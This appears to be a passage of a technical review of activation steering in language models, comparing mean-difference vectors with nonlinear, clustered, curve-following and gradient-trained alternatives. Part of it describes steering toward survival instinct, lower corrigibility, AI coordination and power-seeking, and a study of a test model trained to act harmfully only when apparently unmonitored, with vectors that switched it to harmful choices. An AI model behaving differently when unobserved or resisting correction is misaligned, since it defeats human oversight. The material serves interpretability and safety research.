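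The last column suggests that vector length partly explains some of these correlations. Steerability is the effect per unit of α, and Δ keeps its natural length, so a longer vector gets a steeper slope even if its direction is no better. Length alone predicted steerability fairly well in the Qwen and Gemma models. Braun's slopes have the same problem, because pairs that disagree produce a shorter Δ. But length cannot easily explain why agreement and d′ also predict the share of prompts that move the wrong way, since lengthening a vector enlarges its effects without changing their signs, at least at low strengths. Giving all the vectors the same length before measuring the slopes would show how much of the correlation remains.

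The paper's explanation is that a high ratio means Δ has recovered the true feature direction. In simulated activations with a known direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely Δ matched it. However, every other feature had the same distribution in both classes, so only sampling error could turn Δ away from that direction. A confound would also turn Δ away but, unlike sampling error, would make Δ longer and raise the ratio. The simulation therefore does not show that a high ratio rules out confounds.

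### Classes that overlap along Δ but separate elsewhere

Two classes can overlap along Δ even when another direction separates them well. In the example with truth and formality, d′ was twice as high along the discriminant direction w as along Δ, yet adding Δ was the right way to change truth alone. Overlap along Δ can therefore come from unrelated variation that later layers can filter out.

Braun looked for such cases by fitting linear discriminant analysis and a logistic probe to 500 positive and 500 negative activations for each behaviour. For one poorly steerable behaviour, the classes overlapped along Δ but had little or no overlap along the directions found by the two methods. Across the 36 behaviours, d′ along Δ correlated significantly with d′ along the logistic direction but not with d′ along the discriminant direction. Among behaviours of below-average steerability, d′ along the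 discriminant direction also did not decrease with steerability.

The thesis nevertheless concludes that separation predicts reliable steering whichever projection one uses. The evidence supports this for Δ, and to some extent for the logistic direction, but not for the discriminant direction. Another problem is that Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations he used to fit the directions. A flat boundary can almost always separate so few points in 4,096 dimensions, so the lack of overlap doesn't show that the model represents these behaviours linearly. A fair test would measure d′ on new activations.

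Even a reliable separation would not guarantee that steering works. At α = 1, the steered negative activations have the same mean as the positive ones along every direction, as Braun's plots show for the discriminant and logistic directions. This holds for every behaviour, including those that steering fails to change, so matching the means is not enough to change the answers.

### Information that the model encodes but does not use

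The direction in which two classes differ may have little effect on later layers. Suppose Δ = (0.2, 3), the variance within each class is small, and later layers respond only to the first coordinate. The pairs agree closely and d′ is high, yet adding Δ changes the output very little. One behaviour in Braun's thesis seems to fit this pattern. Its vectors were as stable across subsets of the pairs as those of the most steerable behaviour (average cosine 0.90 for both), but it ranked 32nd of 36 for steerability.

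Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small steering vector v into three factors. The logits again change by about Jv, where J is their matrix of derivatives. Let r be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The softmax then changes the total probability of the concept tokens by approximately the covariance of r and Jv over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. A covariance is a product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

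change ≈ sd(Jv) × sd(r) × corr(r, Jv).

Shafran and Geva call the first factor capacity, which measures how much v affects the output. The second, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept tokens. It is 0.5 at P = 0.5 but only 0.03 at P = 0.001, so a vector for weddings will do little at a position where no word about weddings could plausibly come next. The third, alignment, measures whether the logits that rise belong to the concept. If alignment is negative, steering suppresses the concept.

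They tested these factors on 50 concepts and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. A direction's alignment varied with context, so the same vector could promote a concept in one sentence and suppress it in the next. Braun's score compares two logits and does not involve the probability of the concept, so responsiveness cannot explain the prompts where steering moved his score the wrong way, which are failures of alignment.

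Capacity also helps explain why mean differences steer better than probes. The output was sensitive to only a few dozen directions at any one position, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. At equal length, mean differences had 26% more capacity than probe directions and 90% more than random ones. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the sensitive directions, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%. Ordinary probes evidently put much of their weight on directions that later layers hardly use.

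Studies that break probes down into smaller components also find that the features a probe reads can differ from those that affect the model's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) finds little overlap between the features that determine a probe's score and those that influence the text Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B generate. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks SAE latents by how strongly a probe reads them and by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed far more answers than removing those that ranked high only on the probe's list.

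*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* describes a way to predict whether steering will work without any training. It applies the model's output matrix to the activations at a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens, and measures how often the correct answer is already the top token. Across 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, a concept's highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect in all five models tested. On Llama-8B, steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.77, while probabilities for concepts about odd and even numbers typically changed by less than 0.01.

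This test suits facts with one-word answers better than broad behaviours. In Gemma-2-2B, the score was zero at layer 15 for all five kinds of factual task, and steering there had no effect. But in the same paper, steering refusal worked at the middle layer of another model, and Panickssery and colleagues' behaviour vectors also worked best near the middle. A behaviour can pass through many more layers before it affects a particular word, so a low score at a middle layer is not a good reason to reject a behaviour's vector.

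### Prompts unlike the training texts

A vector can also fail because the prompts differ from the texts that produced it. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions for or against the behaviour to the user's message or the system prompt. Behaviours that were steerable on the original prompts mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, the effects were weaker on the changed prompts, especially for Qwen.

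Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on the old and new prompts, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This dependence on similar behaviour is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

These changes were small, since the questions and the multiple-choice format stayed the same. Moving from answer letters to free text is a larger change. Even the standard test requires some transfer, because Tan et al. and Braun recorded activations at the answer letter but measured the effect of steering one position earlier, where the model predicts the letter.

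### Checks before using a vector

The cheapest check is the split-half cosine. A researcher divides the pairs into two random halves, computes a vector from each and takes the cosine between the two. Unlike a comparison between a subset and the full set, this has an expected value of about zero if there is no true difference. If the half-vectors have a cosine of q, the vector from all the pairs has a cosine of about

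√(2q/(1 + q))

with the true Δ for that kind of text. A value of q = 0.8 gives 0.94 and q = 0.5 gives 0.82. Both halves contain the same confounds, so this check detects only sampling error.

The next check is d′ along Δ, measured on texts not used to build the vector. On the training texts, d′ can be high by chance. With 500 independent texts per class and equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions, even random labels would give a d′ of about 4. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, which reduces this error, but measuring on new texts removes it. Plotting the projections separately for each answer letter, subject or source can also reveal a confound.

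Any steering test needs a control vector of the same length, because a large push in any direction can change the output, as Fel and colleagues' random direction did. But a direction drawn at random from the whole space is a weak control, because it mostly misses the few directions to which later layers respond. A stricter control is made by swapping the labels within a random half of the pairs, recomputing Δ and scaling it to the original length. The result varies in the same directions as real pair differences but has no consistent relation to the behaviour. Repeating this 20 times or more shows how large an effect vectors unrelated to the behaviour can have.

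The researcher should then steer new prompts, including some with different instructions and some that ask for free text, and report both the average effect and the share of prompts that move the wrong way. With 100 prompts, a share of 33% has a standard error of about 5 points. Grouping the results by answer letter would reveal the bias that Tan and colleagues found. These tests can be small, because vectors that work on the original kind of prompt usually work on others too, according to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). The same post recommends checking for side effects with small versions of standard benchmarks and the model's perplexity on high-quality text.

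Side effects are easier to judge relative to the intended effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* divides the rise in the target's probability by the average change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For arithmetic on Gemma-2-2B, this ratio was 0.84 at the layer selected with the logit lens and 0.09 at the middle layer. The unrelated prompts must not contain the target behaviour, because steering is meant to change predictions there. For example, a model steered away from toxic language should assign toxic text a lower probability.

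## What can be done when a concept is not a single shift in activation space?

A steering vector can fail even if the researcher used a large, balanced set of texts. Adding αΔ moves every activation in the same direction by the same distance, and a single shift doesn't suit every concept. The two classes may have the same mean, subtypes may need different shifts, the concept may lie on a curve, or an activation may already contain the concept. Researchers have proposed remedies for each case, but some are nearly the same as adding Δ.

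### Classes with the same mean

Suppose that texts with a concept have activations at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), half at each point, and texts without it at (0, 1) and (0, −1), also half at each. Both means are (0, 0), so Δ = 0 and gives no steering vector. Belrose's theorem implies that no linear probe can detect the concept. But the function x² − y², where x and y are the two coordinates, easily separates the classes, since it equals 1 for every text with the concept and −1 for every text without it.

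Clustering gives usable shifts here. Adding (1, −1) moves a text at (0, 1) to (1, 0), and adding (−1, 1) moves a text at (0, −1) to (−1, 0). These shifts are opposites, so they average to Δ = 0.

We can also compute the mean difference from nonlinear features. If we replace each coordinate with its square, the classes sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their mean difference is (1, −1). Adding it to the squares of (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which is the other class. But (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same squares, so the method also needs a rule for choosing between them when it converts the result back to an activation.

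Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real model, but partial cancellation is plausible and could contribute to the overlap along Δ that Braun found for poorly steerable behaviours. One sign of partial cancellation would be that a nonlinear classifier detects the concept in new texts when a linear one does not.

### Mean differences of random features

A method from June 2026 called HiDRA, by Pham and colleagues, avoids having to choose the nonlinear features by hand. It takes the dot product of the activation with thousands of random vectors, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each result, and computes the mean difference of these features:

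```
draw a random matrix A with more rows than h has coordinates

for each text x in either set:
    z(x) ← σ(A h(x))

D ← average of z(x) with the concept − average without it

while the model runs:
    h ← A⁺ σ⁻¹( σ(A h) + αD )
```

The function σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope s between 0 and 1, so it is easy to undo. The pseudo-inverse of A, written A⁺, gives the activation that best fits the altered dot products.

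HiDRA is related to kernel discriminant analysis, which applies Fisher's method to nonlinear features. Kernel discriminant analysis uses the direction C⁻¹D, where C is the within-class covariance of the features. HiDRA uses D without the inverse covariance, just as Δ is w without it. In refusal tests on two models, with all vectors scaled to the same length, Pham and colleagues found that Δ steered better than a lightly regularised w, probably because w needs far more data.

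In the equal-means example, D is not zero, because for a random vector (a₁, a₂) the feature averages ½(1 − s)|a₁| over texts with the concept and ½(1 − s)|a₂| over texts without it. But the return step can still move an activation the wrong way. With s = 0.5, α = 1 and very many features, the formula moves (0, 1) to about (0, 1.05), slightly further from both concept points. The point stays on the vertical axis because the example is symmetric between left and right.

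At the other extreme, if every dot product keeps the same sign across all texts and after steering, σ only multiplies each one by a constant. Inverting σ cancels that constant, so HiDRA adds exactly αΔ. HiDRA can differ from adding αΔ only when some dot products change sign.

Pham and colleagues compared HiDRA with Δ on multiple-choice questions, using Gemma-2-9B-IT and 50 questions per behaviour. The table shows the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, at the better of two strengths in each direction:

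| Behaviour | No steering | Adding: Δ | Adding: HiDRA | Subtracting: Δ | Subtracting: HiDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Corrigibility | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Hallucination | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Survival instinct | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
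| Sycophancy | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

HiDRA suppressed all six behaviours more strongly than Δ did. When steering was used to increase the behaviours, HiDRA beat Δ on five of them by at most 0.05, and Δ was clearly better on the sixth, immediate rewards. The same α may not have equally strong effects in both methods, so some of the difference may come from steering strength.

On TruthfulQA, a combined score for true and informative answers rose from 40.6 with Δ to 42.2 with HiDRA on Gemma-2-2B, and from 37.1 to 39.1 on Llama-3-8B. The test set had only about 40 questions, so each question accounts for about 2.5 percentage points, and the researchers reported scores at the best strength for each method.

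Two further results make the explanation doubtful. For corrigibility, HiDRA steered better even though the lifted features separated the classes less well than the original activations by Fisher's criterion. For hallucination, raising the number of features from 16,384 to 131,072 should bring the method closer to the kernel theory, but it weakened suppression, and the score rose from 0.08 to 0.24, the same as with Δ.

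Recursive feature machines, which researchers applied to steering in 2025, use a nonlinear predictor to extract a direction. They fit a kernel predictor g of the label and compute its gradient at every training activation. They then form the matrix

M = average of ∇g(h)∇g(h)ᵀ,

which is large in directions to which the predictor is sensitive. The method refits the predictor with distances measured by M, repeats this a few times and takes the top eigenvector of M as the steering vector.

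If the predictor is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, and the top eigenvector is the predictor's weight vector. The method then returns a filter, with the side effects filters can have. In the equal-means example, the predictor x² − y² has gradients (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), so M is twice the identity matrix. M would give zero weight to any unrelated third coordinate, but it ranks all directions in the plane equally. The method can therefore find the plane that contains the concept, but not which way to shift a given text's activations within it.

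### Concepts with several subtypes

Toxic comments include insults, threats and obscenity, and each type may need its own shift. Several studies have also found that refusal spans more than one direction. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, handle subtypes with a method called CHaRS. It groups each set of activations into K clusters and matches source clusters to nearby target clusters, allowing partial matches. Cluster i then gets a shift Dᵢ from its centre to the average of the centres matched with it. While the model runs, CHaRS mixes the shifts:

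h → h + α Σᵢ wᵢ(h)Dᵢ,

where the weights wᵢ(h) sum to 1 and are larger for clusters near h. The shifts between individual clusters vary around their average in at most 2K − 2 dimensions, or 6 for four clusters. A second version of the method keeps only the main directions in this small subspace.

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, proves that CHaRS has a close connection to Δ. If pᵢ is the share of source texts in cluster i, then

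Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = Δ,

however the method matches the clusters. The reason is that averaging the cluster centres, weighted by size, gives back the class means. The push on an activation therefore differs from Δ by Σᵢ (wᵢ(h) − pᵢ)Dᵢ, which is zero if the weights equal the cluster sizes.

In the released CHaRS code for toxicity, the weights nearly equal the cluster sizes because the code clusters averages over whole texts, and the cluster centres are close together compared with their distance from any single token. Makarov found that the average push differed from Δ by only 0.7% to 2.7% of Δ's length. At α = 2, steering one layer with CHaRS and with Δ produced identical text for about half of the prompts. When steering every layer, the two methods were statistically equivalent in all eight tests of toxicity and perplexity on two models with 2 billion parameters, within margins of 10% for toxicity and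 2% for perplexity.

Makarov then built a variant that could differ from Δ, with 32 clusters of single tokens and weights that strongly favour the nearest clusters. At α = 3, toxicity was 37% to 39% lower than with Δ on Gemma-2-2B and 51% to 61% lower on Granite-3.1-2B, depending on the clustering's random initialization. The variant's text was somewhat less fluent than Δ's at equal strength. But Δ needed a higher strength to reach the same toxicity, and in that comparison the variant's perplexity was 7% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite. Two other toxicity classifiers confirmed the improvement on Granite, but only one of them did on Gemma.

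Part of this improvement could come from a better fixed direction rather than from treating subtypes differently. A control built from the same clusters gave every token nearly the same push, though in a different direction from Δ, and it also left about 30% less toxicity than Δ at α = 3.

Clustering before averaging can also help by removing pairs that disagree with the rest. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the benefit depends strongly on the model, and that clustering changes nothing when all the pairs agree. It recommends a pilot of about 12 extra evaluations per concept before adopting the clustered vector. *IDEEA* (2026) matches positive and negative clusters one to one in each attention head, then chooses a direction for each token.

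### Curved and circular concepts

Models often represent the days of the week as a loop. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle and we want to move every answer one day later. If all days are equally common, they remain so after the change, so both classes have the same mean and Δ = 0. Rotating the circle by 360/7 (about 51) degrees would move every day correctly.

One can still build a vector from Monday to Thursday, but it cuts straight through the inside of the loop, where no day lies. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared this straight path with one that follows the loop. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday and averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages,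 then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points along the curve or along the straight line.

Along the curve, the model's answers moved through neighbouring days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's unsteered output distributions and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it:

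| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The deviation was 2.8 times smaller on average. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would produce the natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found bent in a similar way to the fitted curve, which supports the result. For days of the week, the fitted curve had an R² of 0.77 on these activations, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

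Both paths start and end at the same averages, so following the curve offers no advantage for simply turning Monday into Thursday. It helps with intermediate values, such as making an age slightly higher. The tasks also have one-word answers in a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether concepts such as sycophancy have a similar geometry.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also finds that steering along a straight path pushes predictions away from the intended distribution, while following a fitted curve keeps them much closer. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns distances from the model's outputs, so it doesn't need labelled averages or a known order. It reached the target class on all four tasks, but its paths were more natural than those of other methods only when there were few possible answers.

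For behaviours without a known order, *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses kernel PCA, a version of principal component analysis that can capture curves. The method computes the mean difference between the classes in the new coordinates, adds it to the activation there, and maps the result approximately back to activation space. It also restores the part of the activation that the new coordinates miss. On artificial data, this method and Δ performed similarly at low curvature, but Δ got much worse as curvature rose.

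On language models, curveball steering did better than Δ in 10 of 16 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 points, compared with 16 for Δ, but raised a 100-point rudeness score by 26, compared with 86 for Δ. Its largest advantage over Δ was on Phi-3.5-mini, where it raised the probability of corrigible answers by 93 points, compared with 2 for Δ. Δ had almost no effect on any of the four multiple-choice behaviours in that model. Raval and colleagues scaled Δ to length 1, so the range of strengths they tested may have been too low for it.

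### Activations that already contain the concept

A fixed shift can also push an activation too far if it already contains the concept, as Im and Li suggested. The simplest remedy is to set the coordinate along Δ to a target value c:

h → h + (c − v̂ᵀh)v̂, where v̂ is Δ scaled to length 1.

With c = 3, an activation whose coordinate is 1 moves by 2, and one whose coordinate is already 3 does not move. Abdullaev and colleagues point out that CHaRS can use the same rule with c = 0, which removes the coordinate instead of raising it.

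However, other features can affect the coordinate along Δ. In the first truth and formality example, true statements average (1, 0) and false ones average (−1, 0), measured from the overall mean. A false statement with 2 units more formality than average has an activation of (0.2, 1.6). Setting its first coordinate to 1 adds only 0.8 units of truth instead of the required 2, because formality has already raised that coordinate. A true statement with 2 units less formality than average is at (−0.2, −1.6), so the same edit adds 1.2 units of truth when none are required.

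LEACE suggests a better rule, which measures the concept with the filter w and moves along the pattern Δ:

h → h + [wᵀ(μ₊ − h) / wᵀΔ] Δ.

The false statement now gets 1.89 units of truth and the true one 0.11, close to the ideal 2 and 0. However, the researcher must estimate the covariance matrix to compute w.

Curveball steering varies its step size without such a rule, because a step of fixed length in the curved coordinates can have different lengths in the original ones. The resulting steps are not necessarily the right size. Raval and colleagues checked whether activations further from their positive partners received larger steps. The rank correlation was 0.54 for self-awareness but −0.42 for corrigibility, and at most 0.14 in absolute value for the four personality traits.

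### Vectors trained by gradient descent

Another approach drops class means altogether and searches for a vector that produces the desired output. The researcher freezes the model's weights and adjusts v to minimise

L(v) = −Σ log P(desired text | prompt, with v added to the activations),

usually with a limit on the length of v. Starting from v = 0, the first step of gradient descent goes along the average gradient of the log-probability, the direction that raises it fastest for its length. The mean difference contains no information about this gradient, which may be why trained vectors scored so much higher than Δ on AxBench.

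Training can find a single vector that works even in the equal-means example. Suppose later layers compute x² − y² and produce the behaviour when the result is positive. Adding (2, 0) moves the texts without the concept to (2, 1) and (2, −1), which both score 3, and those with the concept to (3, 0) and (1, 0), which score 9 and 1. All four scores are positive, so the vector works although Δ is zero. But (−2, 0) works equally well, so the vector that training finds depends on where the search starts, and either vector moves one of the points far outside the original data.

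Training a vector requires no contrasting texts, and sometimes one example is enough. In 2025, researchers trained vectors on single prompts to make a desired reply more likely, an unwanted one less likely, or both. They tried this on a test model that developers had trained to choose harmful actions only when it appeared to be unmonitored. Adding the best vector, which was trained on one prompt where the model behaved well, switched 93% of harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it switched 83% of harmful choices to harmless ones. An earlier mean-difference vector had made the model choose harmful actions whether researchers added or subtracted it.

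Those figures are for the best vector, and success varied widely with the training prompt. Vectors trained on different prompts had very low cosine similarity even when they had similar effects, so a trained vector is weak evidence about how the model represents a concept. Δ has a fixed definition, so a researcher knows what the estimate will converge to with more data and which differences between the classes it includes. Training can instead produce any direction that lowers the loss.

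The loss may also miss the behaviour the researcher cares about. After making a false statement, Gemma-2-2B-it often corrects itself with a phrase such as "Just kidding!". Vectors trained to suppress this correction removed the phrase, but the model still switched to true statements without warning, so counting only the phrase would have made the suppression look completely successful.
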